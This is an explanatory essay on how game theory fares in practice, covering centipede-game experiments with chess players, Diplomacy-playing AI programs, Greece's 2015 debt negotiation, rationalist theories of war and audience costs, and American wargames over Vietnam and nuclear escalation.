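Researchers disagree about whether experts play the equilibrium in the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass, and every pass doubles the total money. The table shows what each player gets, in dollars.

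| Game ends when | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at turn 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Second player stops at turn 2 | 2 | 8 |
| First player stops at turn 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Second player stops at turn 4 | 8 | 32 |
| First player stops at turn 5 | 64 | 16 |
| Second player stops at turn 6 | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody stops | 256 | 64 |

At turn 6 the second player gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so the second player should stop. The first player can foresee this, and at turn 5 should take $64 rather than end up with $32. The same argument works at every earlier turn, so the first player should take $4 at the start and forgo a chance at $256. Game theorists use the term "backward induction" for this way of reasoning from the end of the game to the start.

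Students almost never stop at the start of a centipede game. But in *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69% of highly ranked chess players stopped there, including every grandmaster. They argued that chess players reason backwards by habit and expect each other to do so.

In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the experiment at two American chess tournaments and got almost the opposite result. Only 3.9% of the first players stopped at the start, and none of the 16 grandmasters among them did. Those who passed earned $44.85 on average.

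Levitt and colleagues also had their chess players play Race to 100 to test whether they could reason backwards at all. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 90 has won, because the opponent can't reach 100 and must leave it within reach. The same goes for 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win. In 57% of the games, one player reached 10 and made no mistake after that. But the skill was fragile, even among strong chess players. When they could add up to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 13% of games went perfectly from the first move.

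Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Between them they had ten chances to stop the centipede game at the first turn, and they passed every time. They could evidently reason backwards, but had other motives for not stopping. Some players wanted to be generous. Of those who reached the sixth turn, 37% passed, even though passing was certain to cost them $64. One grandmaster explained, "But this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue."

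The large difference between the two studies is hard to explain. Levitt and colleagues copied the earlier tournament experiment closely. Their pairs also played Race to 100, but those who played the centipede game first behaved much like the rest. The chess players in the two studies may have differed in how well they knew each other, or in how used they were to making deals, such as agreeing to a draw when it suits both.

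The first player needs to estimate what the opponent will do but doesn't need to explain it. Passing with a plan to stop at turn 3 pays $2 if the opponent stops at turn 2 and $16 otherwise. On average, that beats a certain $4 unless the chance of the opponent stopping is above 6 in 7, or about 86%. In the games that Levitt and colleagues ran, about 10% ended at the second turn. With the same payoffs, stopping at once might have been right among the players Palacios-Huerta and Volij studied, but it was plainly wrong at the American tournaments.

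### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Players need allies because a unit usually needs another unit's support to take a defended province, and allies can support each other's attacks. A support order must exactly match the move it supports. Players normally negotiate between turns, but in the "no-press" version they can communicate only through their moves.

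In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) at what is now Meta tested whether self-play would work in Diplomacy as it had in poker. They trained a program, DORA, entirely against itself. In a two-player version, DORA took 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players. But a program trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of the time. DORA only approximated an equilibrium, and the zero-sum guarantee holds only for an exact one.

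In the seven-player game, seven equally good players would score 14.3% each. One copy of DORA scored 11% among six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, while one SearchBot scored 1.1% among six DORAs. Both programs did badly as outsiders, so a lack of skill doesn't fully explain the scores. Diplomacy seems to have many equilibria, and DORA had learned one that people don't use. When two allies attack a province, for example, either can attack while the other supports, but they fail if each expects the other to attack. When the researchers trained a second DORA by the same method, one copy of either version scored only 3% to 8% among six copies of the other.

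The researchers' solution, which they published in 2022, was to tie the program's play to human data. They first trained a model to imitate human players. A new program, Diplodocus, then chose moves to maximise

expected score − λ × (distance from human play),

where λ (lambda) sets how much the distance matters. With a very large λ the program simply imitates people, and with λ at zero it ignores them. Diplodocus assumed that its opponents had various values of λ, some of them fairly high, but used a low one itself. It therefore expected roughly human behaviour and looked for a strong reply to it.

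Bakhtin and colleagues tested this in 200 games, each with one program and six people. The better version of Diplodocus scored 27% on average and ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd. A program that learned only to exploit the imitation model came sixth, with 23%. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is large. Three expert players also judged the games without knowing which program was which, and the one they most wanted to cooperate with was a version of Diplodocus.

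Later in 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, introduced Cicero, a program that used a language model to negotiate with people in English and tried to infer their beliefs and plans from their messages. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average. A follow-up, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), found that Cicero was worse than people at persuasion and deception, and concluded that it won mainly through good tactics.

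These were special-purpose programs, each built through years of work on a single game. Attention has since moved to general-purpose language models, which people consult about conflicts that don't have thousands of recorded games to learn from. These models may incorrectly predict how people play. In the beauty contest, most of the models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested guessed lower than people do.

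### When is the equilibrium move safe?

A strategist can play the equilibrium move without knowing much about the opponent if the move is dominant, or if the game has two players and is zero-sum. The strategist still has to be right about the players, options, payoffs and rules.

Few political conflicts are zero-sum. In the land dispute between governments A and B, both sides lose 10 if they go to war. A can be sure of losing no more than 1 only by conceding. In the equilibrium where each side holds with probability 2/11, A loses about 0.2 on average. But if B is certain to hold, A loses about 2.6 on average with the same strategy. In poker, the equilibrium strategy also minimizes the worst-case average loss, but here it doesn't.

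In games like this, the strategist needs evidence about the particular players involved. If there are several equilibria, the strategist also needs evidence of which one the others expect, since two allies who each follow a different equilibrium perfectly can still send their armies to the wrong places. The best evidence is a record of how people have behaved in the same position. Diplomacy players had left records of thousands of games, but a finance minister facing a new crisis may have only a handful of loosely similar cases.

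## What went wrong in Greece's 2015 negotiation with the eurozone?

Greece probably failed to win debt relief in 2015 because its creditors were more willing to risk a Greek exit from the euro than its government had expected, and because its own prime minister was unwilling to go through with one. Yanis Varoufakis, the finance minister for most of the negotiation, was a professor of game theory. The case is weaker evidence that game theory fails in practice than his background suggests, because Greece was in a poor position before he took office and the government never carried out his full plan.

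### From the election to the third bailout

By January 2015 the Greek economy had shrunk by more than a quarter since its debt crisis began. *Varoufakis faces challenge of turning game theory into triumph* (Giugliano, 2015) put government debt at more than 175% of annual output. Greece depended on its second bailout, a programme of loans in return for spending cuts and reforms. The European Commission, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) supervised the programme, and Greeks called the three institutions the troika.

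The left-wing party Syriza won 36.3% of the vote on January 25, 2015, and formed a government with a small nationalist party (Tooze, 2018, *A Modern Greek Tragedy*). Its leader, Alexis Tsipras, had promised to end austerity and reduce the debt. His finance minister, Yanis Varoufakis, expected a fight. *Holding out for a better deal* (Pitsoulis and Schwuchow, 2015) quotes an interview from that month in which Varoufakis said Greece must be "prepared to blow the whole thing up" if the creditors did not take it seriously. He negotiated mainly in the Eurogroup, where the finance ministers of the euro countries meet.

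The second bailout was due to expire on February 28. Without an extension, the ECB would probably have stopped the emergency lending that kept Greek banks open. Greece asked for an extension and got one until the end of June. Varoufakis later wrote that he signed the request "with revulsion in my stomach". *Yanis Varoufakis’s Account of the Greek Crisis* (Toussaint, 2018) quotes this passage in arguing from the left that the request was the first capitulation.

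Talks about reforms dragged on through the spring, while the creditors withheld €7.2 billion in loans. The talks broke off on June 26, and Tsipras called a referendum on the creditors' terms. Savers were already pulling their money out, and the ECB did not raise its emergency lending, so the government closed the banks and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. On June 30 the bailout expired and Greece missed a payment of about €1.6 billion to the IMF, which no advanced economy had done before.

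On July 5, 61.3% of voters rejected the terms, and Varoufakis resigned. Eight days later, after a 17-hour summit, Tsipras agreed to a third bailout. The table compares the terms.

| | Greece sought | Creditors offered before the vote | Greece accepted in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Debt** | Restructuring, mainly by swapping old debt for new debt on easier terms | No write-off | No write-off, but a promise to consider easier terms later |
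| **Loans** | A few months of finance, and no new loans without a credible plan for growth | About €15.5 billion for a five-month extension | €82–86 billion, including €10–25 billion for the banks |
| **Budget** | An end to austerity | Further cuts and reforms | Pension cuts, tax reform and automatic spending limits, with lower surplus targets |
| **Control** | An end to troika supervision | Continued supervision | Loans paid out only as reforms passed, and a fund to sell €50 billion of state assets |

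thetimes.gr's *Tsipras on the Political Drama of July 2015* (2025) calls the final deal harsher than the one voters had rejected, which is the usual view. Pitsoulis and Schwuchow reply that the lower surplus targets were worth about €20 billion to Greece, and that the deal came with a €35 billion investment plan. They also count the bigger loan as a gain. That is less convincing, because Greece has to repay the loan, and it needed more money partly because months of deadlock had damaged its economy and its banks.

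### One payoff in the game of chicken

*Varoufakis's dogma*, a critical article in openDemocracy, summed up the Greek strategy as a belief that Europe would ultimately back down because it stood to lose about €1 trillion. Tsipras had thought similarly for years. In the London Review of Books' *Adults in the Room*, a reviewer recalls him saying in 2012 that Greece's "big weapon" was the damage its collapse would do to European banks.

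The negotiation was the game of chicken between governments A and B, with Greece as A, the creditors as B, and a Greek exit in place of war. In the original table, each side lost 10 in a crash. Suppose the creditors would lose only 0.5 and nothing else changes.

| | Creditors concede | Creditors hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Greece concedes** | 0, 0 | −1, +2 |
| **Greece holds** | +2, −1 | −10, −0.5 |

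Whatever Greece does, the creditors now do better by holding. If Greece concedes, they get 2 instead of 0, and if Greece holds, they lose 0.5 instead of 1. Greece's best reply is to concede, because it then loses 1 instead of 10. If Greece commits to holding, as A did to win the original game, it loses 10 because the creditors still hold.

More generally, if the creditors would lose c in a crash, they should concede only if they think the chance that Greece will hold is above 2/(1 + c). This threshold was 18% in the original game, and it rises to 50% when c is 3. Once c falls to 1, which is also what they would lose by conceding, they have no reason to concede even if they fully believe the threat.

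Varoufakis says his strategy did not depend on the creditors' payoffs. In *Was defeat inevitable?* (2018), he ranks a debt restructuring inside the euro as the best outcome for Greece, a forced exit as second, and capitulation as the worst. If exit really was better than capitulation, Greece should have held out whatever it expected the creditors to do, and its refusal to budge was not a bluff.

The logic is sound, but if the creditors also preferred a crash to conceding, it leads to a Greek exit, which Varoufakis says he would have regretted but accepted. Tsipras would not accept it. Varoufakis himself sounded less sure in July 2015, when he told Lambert (2015), in *Yanis Varoufakis full transcript*, that leaving a currency union takes a great deal of expertise and that Greece might not have it.

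### What did the creditors fear?

Nobody has measured the creditors' payoffs, and the figure of −0.5 is only an illustration, but the creditors probably feared a Greek exit less in 2015 than they had a few years before. Tooze (2017) notes in *Reading Varoufakis* that Greece now owed about 85% of its debt to governments and official bodies, so a default was less of a threat to private banks. Three days before the Greek election, the ECB also announced that it would buy government bonds on a huge scale. Tooze argues that this protected Portugal, Spain and Italy from contagion, in which investors alarmed about one country sell the bonds of others. Pitsoulis and Schwuchow agree that the eurozone felt better prepared and that contagion did not appear.

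For other eurozone governments, conceding may have carried a political risk as well as a financial one. Varoufakis told Lambert that the governments of other indebted countries were "the most energetic enemies of our government". They had imposed painful cuts, and if Greece got better terms, their voters would ask why they had not fought for the same. Varoufakis (2025), in *Jacobin’s ‘On the Legacy of Greece’s Oxi Referendum’*, names Portugal, Ireland and Spain, and recalls Spain's prime minister using Greece's troubles as a warning against the Spanish left-wing party Podemos. Varoufakis may have misjudged his opponents' motives, but a government facing a rival like Podemos would have had a clear reason to want Syriza to fail.

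There is also evidence that the creditors feared an exit. Varoufakis cites a September 2015 interview in which the ECB's vice-president said the creditors would never have let Greece leave, because the damage to Europe would have been too great. Officials have an obvious reason to say this once the danger has passed. If it is true, the creditors were still playing chicken and held firm because they correctly expected Greece to yield. Their behaviour would have looked the same either way, so we cannot tell from the outcome alone whether Greece misjudged the damage a crash would do or the creditors saw through its threat.

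Varoufakis had a plan to make a breakdown in the talks more damaging for the rest of the eurozone. If the ECB shut the Greek banks, he wanted to write down the Greek bonds it had bought in 2010 and 2011 and still held, which had a face value of about $33 billion. European judges had allowed the ECB's new bond-buying only on conditions, and according to Varoufakis its president, Mario Draghi, had pledged that the bank would not let the bonds it held default. After a write-down, German opponents of bond-buying could have gone back to court, and the ECB might have had to stop supporting Italy.

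Tooze calls the plan ingenious and potentially very powerful. People close to Varoufakis confirmed to him that the order existed in draft. But he notes that Varoufakis never discusses what the plan would have done to Portugal, Spain and Italy, which were supposed to bear the risk. Another reviewer, Pavlos Roufos, doubted it would have worked, since European leaders had repeatedly bent their own rules during the crisis. Varoufakis answers that this rule was different because a fragile truce between Draghi and the head of Germany's central bank depended on it.

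Greece never tested the plan. Varoufakis says that two and a half months after he took office, Tsipras's office told the ECB not to worry, because it would not let him carry out the plan. If so, Greece gave up its best threat before using it. When the banks closed, Varoufakis proposed writing down the bonds, issuing IOUs and taking control of Greece's central bank. He lost the vote among six senior colleagues by four to two.

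His later account also makes the preparations sound more thorough than they may have been. According to Protothema's *10+1 unknown stories and testimonies about the 17 days that shook Greece*, he went on television shortly before the election and cheerfully dismissed the idea of an ECB cut-off, though he may have been trying to calm savers.

### Bargaining at home

Neither Greece nor the creditors were a single player, although the table treats them that way. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which ministers bargain with each other while also bargaining at home with the cabinet, parliament and voters who must approve the result. A deal is possible only if it is acceptable at home on both sides.

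Domestic opposition can strengthen a negotiator, but too much of it prevents a deal. Suppose the talks are about how large a budget surplus Greece must run. The Greek parliament will accept a target of up to 2% of national income, and the German parliament will not lend unless the target is at least 1%. Any target between 1% and 2% can pass. If Greek voters push their parliament's limit down to 1.2%, the Greek minister can truthfully refuse anything higher, and Greece gets a better deal. If they push it down to 0.5%, there is no deal, because no target is acceptable to both parliaments.

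The referendum could have worked this way, and Tsipras told voters that a No would strengthen his hand. But he also told them it was not a mandate for a break with Europe. The vote made the creditors' terms harder to accept without making an exit any easier. The creditors also had their own voters to consider, since a new bailout needed approval in several parliaments, including Germany's. Varoufakis told Lambert that Wolfgang Schäuble, the German finance minister, had objected that the 19 euro countries held elections all the time, and their agreements would mean nothing if each election could change them.

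Ministers could not always speak for their own side. Tooze retells an episode in which Varoufakis and Schäuble agreed in private that Greece was insolvent, but neither had authority to negotiate a restructuring or an exit. Schäuble did not want his chancellor, Angela Merkel, to be the one to raise an exit, so he suggested that Tsipras ask her to deny rumours that Schäuble favoured one. That would open the subject without either leader proposing it. Tsipras brought it up, but Merkel refused to discuss it, and the two ministers could go no further.

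The Greek cabinet was split over leaving the euro. Some ministers wanted to leave, while Varoufakis wanted to stay but preferred leaving to surrender. Tsipras wanted an agreement inside the euro, and in his 2025 memoir, *Ithaca*, he is scathing about the preparations for any other outcome. Sadana's *Tsipras slams Polakis, Zoe, Varoufakis, Pappas, Kasselakis, admires Prokopis* reproduces his account of a plan to pay pensioners in coupons, or in electronic credits they could spend by phone, if euros ran out. "We won't last a single day," Tsipras told Varoufakis. A team of about five people had planned on paper how to manage an exit, but the government never decided to prepare the country for one.

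Varoufakis and Tsipras still disagree about why Tsipras called the referendum. Varoufakis says Tsipras hoped to lose it, because a respectable defeat would have given him permission to surrender, and remembers finding him distraught on the night of the result. Tsipras says he believed a No could open new paths, according to Pagenews.gr's *Alexis Tsipras* (2025). Both men have reputations to defend, but neither account is absurd, because the polls had predicted a close result and the government campaigned for a No.

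Backing down hurt Tsipras less than a strategist might have assumed. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the damage leaders suffer at home when they retreat from a public stand. Tsipras broke his main promise in July, called an election in August and won it in September by more than expected.

### Manners in the Eurogroup

The political scientist Christopher Bickerton thinks the talks failed over etiquette more than policy. He argues that the two sides came close to a deal and that many officials were open to debt relief. But ministers in the Eurogroup were supposed to set aside national interests. They talked in confidence, as experts looking for a solution, and helped each other overcome opposition at home. Varoufakis announced his demands in public, repeated them in the meeting room, and insisted on taking any change back to Athens for approval. Bickerton thinks this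 made agreement impossible.

Varoufakis's description of the meetings fits this fairly well. He told Lambert that when he presented economic arguments, the other ministers stared blankly, and he might as well have "sung the Swedish national anthem". The customs he was breaking were also hard to find in writing. Dijsselbloem (2018), in *The Euro Crisis*, explains that the Eurogroup, which he chaired, is not a formal EU institution. When Dijsselbloem moved to hold a meeting without Greece, Varoufakis asked for a legal opinion, and an official replied that the group did not exist in law. An outsider could easily have concluded that the group had no rules.

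Varoufakis secretly recorded the meetings, and Mediapart's *Secret tapes reveal Eurogroup handling Greek debt crisis* describes repeated hostility towards Greece between February and July. Dijsselbloem later said everything became easier once Euclid Tsakalotos replaced Varoufakis, according to Protothema's *Dijsselbloem*.

However, easier meetings did not bring debt relief. Tsakalotos was already finance minister when Greece accepted the July terms. This suggests that manners were not the main problem, though it doesn't refute Bickerton, because Greece was weaker by then, with its banks closed. Germany opposed any write-off from the start and would have refused better-mannered Greek ministers too.

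### Could a better strategist have won?

In *No Time for Games in Europe*, Varoufakis (2015) denied that he was playing a game. He complained that game theory takes the players' motives for granted, whereas "the whole point is to forge new motives". He wanted creditors and debtors to start thinking as Europeans with a common interest. He also promised that Greece would not cross its red lines, whatever the consequences, because doing so would be wrong. A negotiator who acts on principle is harder to scare, and some readers took the denial for a clever move. openDemocracy's *What's in a game* also reads it that way.

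The objection to game theory is sound because a payoff table cannot represent an attempt to change the payoffs. But there is little sign that Varoufakis's attempt succeeded. By his account, IMF head Christine Lagarde told him privately that he was right and the programme could not work. She added that too much political capital had gone into it, and that both their careers depended on going along with it. She agreed with him, perhaps from the start, but still had the same reasons to refuse. In 2018 he wrote that he had never expected logic to win the creditors over, and that his moderate proposals were meant partly to win public opinion.

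In *Can Greece and Germany strike a deal?* (February 2015), Kaletsky blamed Varoufakis rather than game theory, writing that Varoufakis's swings between aggression and weakness were "the opposite of what game theory would dictate". His model was Draghi, who had argued with Germany for months about whether euro countries would share losses on the bonds the ECB bought. At the last moment Draghi gave way on that point, which he thought unimportant, and got a far larger bond-buying programme than Germany wanted. Kaletsky thought Greece should have demanded debt cancellation until the end and then traded the demand for relief from austerity.

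This is sensible advice, though the comparison gives Draghi too much credit. The ECB could start buying bonds without Germany's consent, but Greece needed others to lend it money. Kaletsky did forecast the result well, as he thought Greece would most likely back down and possibly replace its finance minister. Gligorov reached a similar conclusion that month by writing out a game. In his ranking of the outcomes, the euro area did better by refusing to cooperate whatever Greece did, so it would wait for Greece to give up. A written game can evidently point to the right answer if the analyst guesses the payoffs well.

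Pitsoulis and Schwuchow defend the Greek strategy as rational. They argue that a threat to leave the euro on purpose was hard to believe, but that Greece could threaten to let things drift until it fell out by accident. They borrow the idea from Schelling, who imagined two climbers tied together. One can frighten the other by moving closer to the cliff's edge, without intending to jump.

In the model, p is the chance of an accidental exit if Greece keeps holding out, q is the chance that Greece is truly committed to holding out, and C is the creditors' loss from such an exit. A concession is worth making if the creditors would lose less than p × q × C by making it. If p is 0.5, q is 0.6 and C is 10, the product is 3, so they should make a concession that loses them 2 but not one that loses them 4.

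A No vote would make reform so unpopular that, without a better offer, even an uncommitted Greek government would prefer an orderly exit. If the creditors lose 3 from an orderly exit, they now face a 30% chance of losing 10 and a 70% chance of losing 3. Their average loss is 5.1, so the concession, which loses them 4, is now worthwhile. Greece therefore gains by gambling on the referendum and the creditors gain by waiting for the result, though both might have been better off with a deal in March.

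The model shows only that stubbornness on both sides could have been rational, not that it was. Pitsoulis and Schwuchow did not estimate the chances or the costs. They worked through three cases and picked the one that resembled events. Another case would have fit a quick Greek surrender. They also count Tsipras's re-election as a sign of success, which may be fair to Tsipras but is little evidence of whether Greece gained. Still, the risk of an accident was real. Tsipras recalls walking out of the July summit convinced that Greece had lost the euro, until the French president followed him and persuaded him to return.

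Perhaps no strategist could have done much better. Greece's reservation value, the worst deal it would accept rather than walk away, got worse each week as savings left the banks. Pitsoulis and Schwuchow cite a later argument by Kaletsky that a default threat is credible only while a government can pay its own wages and pensions without new loans. By July, Greece could not do this. Kaletsky also notes that Ireland and Cyprus, whose finance ministers were not game theorists, had given in to similar threats.

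Greece's weakness is a good explanation for why it got no debt relief, but a poorer one for the bank closures, which an earlier settlement might have avoided. Nobody can rerun the negotiation to see whether a different minister, or keeping the threat to the ECB's bonds in place, would have changed the outcome. The negotiation is also famous partly because it went badly, so we can't use it to judge how often game theorists help or harm the governments they serve.

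The error with the clearest evidence concerns Greece's own payoffs. Varoufakis says that before he became finance minister, he and Tsipras agreed that leaving the euro was better than capitulating, and he blames their defeat on Tsipras's later change of mind. If that is right, the most important payoff in his game changed even though he had checked it with the person who would make the decision.

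## Why do threats that work on paper misfire in crises and wargames?

On paper, a threat works when the opponent believes it and would rather concede than have it carried out. In a crisis, the opponent may think the threat is a bluff, or take it as proof that an attack is coming whether or not it concedes. It may also understand the threat and still prefer to fight. American planners ran into all of these problems over Vietnam and in two large wargames, exercises in which players make decisions for the sides in a conflict and see the results. The games provide weaker evidence than accounts of them suggest.

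### Why governments fight at all

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes don't.

Suppose governments A and B can divide their disputed land in any proportion. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of taking all of it, and each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the land in the fighting. A expects 60 − 10 = 50% from war, so it will accept any share above 50%. B expects 40 − 10 = 30%, so it will accept any deal that leaves A with less than 70%. Any division that gives A between 50% and 70% is better for both sides than war. If each side lost 20% instead, the range would widen to between 40% and 80%. The threat of war sets these limits without either side having to carry it out.

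Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* identifies two ways in which rational governments can still end up fighting. One is that each side can have private information about its strength and determination, and a reason to lie about it. Suppose B must make A a final offer on dividing some land. B thinks there is an 80% chance that A's leaders see the losses from war as equal to 10% of the land's value, in which case they will accept half the land. There is a 20% chance that they don't mind the losses at all and will hold out for 60%. If B offers 60%, it gets peace and keeps 40%. If it offers 50%, it keeps 50% four times out of five and gets the equivalent of 30% from a war otherwise, an average of 46%. B should make the lower offer and accept a one-in-five risk of war. A can't avert the war by announcing that it is determined, because a less determined A would say the same to get a better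 offer.

The other cause is that nobody can enforce the two sides' promises. Suppose A is growing stronger, and next year it will have an 80% chance of winning. It could then demand up to 90% of the land. A may promise today not to, but B has no reason to believe it. B expects 30% from fighting now and perhaps only 10% if it waits, so it may attack now. Fearon also considered disputes over something the two sides can't divide, such as a holy city. Powell (2006) argues that these are commitment problems too, because the two sides could avoid a war by drawing lots for the city if each trusted the other to accept the result.

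The model explains why wars are possible better than it predicts any particular war. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a single war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the example above, B makes the same sensible offer whether it leads to peace or to war.

### Do leaders pay for backing down?

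A determined government needs a way to show that it is not bluffing. Fearon suggested in 1994 that audience costs, the domestic political penalty for backing down, could do this. In the earlier game of chicken, A should hold only if it thinks the chance that B will hold is below 18%. If A's president vows on television to hold, and breaking the vow would lower A's payoff by 4 points, that limit rises to 55%. If the penalty is more than 9 points, A should hold whatever B does, and B, knowing this, should concede.

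In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used survey experiments to test whether the public punishes empty threats. Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out from the beginning, and others that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. Under a wide range of conditions, people disapproved more of the president who had made the threat, and their disapproval grew with the level of escalation.

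But a threat binds a leader only if backing down would be worse than carrying it out. Robert Trager notes in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare audience costs with what a leader would lose by going to war. If retreat would lower a president's approval by 10 points and a bloody war would lower it by 20, the president should still retreat, and an opponent who knows this can ignore the threat.

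Historians have also had trouble finding audience costs outside surveys. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of them, partly because leaders think it unwise to make threats that leave them no way out. Marc Trachtenberg studied about a dozen great-power crises and also found that audience costs did not play an important part.

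Supporters of the theory reasonably reply that leaders who fear these costs will avoid empty threats, so historians will find few who were punished for making one. The caution that Snyder and Borghard describe could even reflect this fear. But leaders who avoid binding threats can't be getting much leverage from them. And leaders who do back down may be able to explain it away, as Tsipras did when he won re-election after accepting the bailout he had campaigned against.

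### Force as a message

Thomas Schelling thought governments could also send messages by using force. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he described war as a kind of bargaining in which the power to hurt matters most while some of it is still in reserve. A government can launch a small attack to show an opponent what a larger one would be like. It can also stop short of an obvious boundary, such as a river or the first use of nuclear weapons, to show that it wants to keep the war limited.

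An attack is strong evidence of determination only if an undetermined attacker would be much less likely to make it. Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance that A is determined to fight on, and that a determined A would bomb B 90% of the time. If an undetermined A would bomb only 10% of the time, then bombing raises B's estimate from 40% to 86%. But if bombing carries so little risk for A that even an undetermined A would do it 80% of the time, B's estimate rises only to 43%. Planners like air raids because they put few of their own people at risk, but for the same reason the raids are weak evidence of how much a government is willing to lose.

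The sender and receiver may also disagree about those percentages. A may think its bombing was a drastic step that only a determined government would take, while B thinks any rich country with an air force would have done it. The political scientist Robert Jervis studied such disagreements in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) and *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that governments fit new information into what they already believe about an opponent. They tend to overestimate how much planning went into the opponent's actions, so they may take a general's blunder for a deliberate message. They also assume their own intentions are obvious, so a government that thinks of itself as defensive concludes that an opponent who arms in response must be aggressive.

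These habits undermine the assumption that everyone sees the same game. A theorist can model a receiver who misreads a signal, but still has to know how the receiver will misread it.

### Bombing North Vietnam

American officials tested a bombing campaign in wargames before they ordered the real one. The archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* describes a game held at the Pentagon's request from April 6 to 9, 1964, to test proposed American strategies in an escalating war. Three teams of about 15 people from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies took part. The umpires were free to use their own judgement in deciding what each move led to.

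War on the Rocks quotes the director's conclusion that North Vietnam could probably "absorb any quantity of punishment" that South Vietnam could deliver by air and commando raids, while keeping up its pressure in the South. That conclusion is about South Vietnam's forces, not a full American air campaign. The report also found that the strategy would need strong support from Congress and the public. In a 1966 game, after the real bombing had begun, the American team and the umpires still disagreed about when or how the bombing could bring the North to negotiate.

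Later accounts make the warnings sound clearer. Kempster's (1985) Los Angeles Times article on another Pentagon game, played in late summer 1964, was headlined *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*. In Halberstam's story, which Armstrong repeated, the players concluded that not bombing at all would be best. Both accounts appeared after the bombing had failed, when it was easy to remember the players as certain.

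The Hoover Institution lists senior officials among the participants in the SIGMA games, including the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the air force general Curtis LeMay. It accepts that the games predicted that the bombing would fail and the war would be long and costly, but finds little evidence that they influenced policy. At another Hoover event, the historian and retired general H. R. McMaster said the administration had ignored the games.

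It is less clear how much Schelling influenced the bombing. His friend John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor, became a senior Pentagon official and helped plan it. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the journalist Fred Kaplan recounts that McNaughton asked Schelling what the United States should demand of North Vietnam and how bombing could make it comply. They talked for more than an hour and could not find a good answer. Schelling did say the bombing should last no more than a few weeks, because by then it would be clear whether it was working.

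That recollection came long after the event, so the planning papers in the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history that leaked in 1971, are better evidence of what officials intended. In late 1964 they considered an option called "progressive squeeze-and-talk", in which the United States would slowly increase its attacks while offering to negotiate. This closely resembles Schelling's ideas, but officials could have arrived at it without him. President Johnson feared that heavier bombing would bring China into the war, which was reason enough to go slowly.

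The sustained bombing, Operation Rolling Thunder, lasted from March 1965 until November 1968. The Americans gradually added targets and paused several times to give the North a chance to respond. North Vietnam repaired the damage, received supplies from the Soviet Union and China, and sent more soldiers south. Formal talks opened in May 1968, after Johnson stopped bombing most of the North.

Some of the signals may have failed because the North misread them. A pause that Washington meant as an offer could look like weakness. But the North may also have understood the message and rejected it. Suppose its leaders valued winning the South at 50 and expected bombing to destroy things worth 20. They should then have fought on even if they were certain that the bombs would fall, so a clearer signal would not have helped much. American generals argued that heavier bombing from the beginning would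 have worked. Nobody can test this, and heavier bombing would have carried a higher risk of war with China.

### Nuclear weapons in Proud Prophet

Schelling directed the umpires in Proud Prophet, a secret American wargame held in June 1983. In War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2026), Frank Jones of the US Army War College describes how several hundred officers and officials played out a war between NATO and the Soviet Union. The American team used NATO's actual doctrine and a modified version of the real nuclear war plan. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and Joint Chiefs chairman John Vessey made the final American decisions, and two stand-ins hid their involvement from the other players.

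According to Jones, the war began when the Soviet team released a biological agent in Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to work out who had done it. Soviet forces then attacked and began to break through, so Weinberger ordered limited use of small nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied in kind. The front stabilised, but both sides moved to larger weapons. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Strikes on military targets also hit cities. Weinberger finally ordered the all-out attack that NATO doctrine prescribed, and the game ended with half a billion dead.

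The Americans had assumed that the Soviets would stop and accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike. Firing a nuclear shell was supposed to show that NATO was determined but wanted to keep the war small. The Soviet team apparently reacted to the determination and the damage, not the restraint. Jones writes that Weinberger and Vessey then discarded several ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons.

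However, the public record is thin. The Pentagon has released the official report only with heavy redactions and without its findings. The account of what Weinberger and Vessey learned comes from *The Second Nuclear Age*, a 2012 book by Paul Bracken, a chronicler of the game. Much of the rest comes from a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger. Both men were there, but they recalled it decades later, and neither was neutral about its importance.

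The retellings also disagree. Jones describes a single war that grew step by step, while a popular account quoted in *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end* describes a series of scenarios, with and without China, including some in which the United States struck first. Jones says in one place that the Soviet team answered the first nuclear shells in kind, and in another that it answered limited strikes with massive retaliation. The difference matters because a response in kind suggests that each side matched and then slightly exceeded the other, while massive retaliation suggests that the Soviet team never accepted the idea of a limited nuclear war.

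Americans played both sides of the game, and the Soviet team worked from Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Jones concludes that the American team misunderstood Soviet doctrine. The game showed that one group of Americans could not signal restraint to another, even with a hotline, but it is not evidence of what Soviet leaders would have done.

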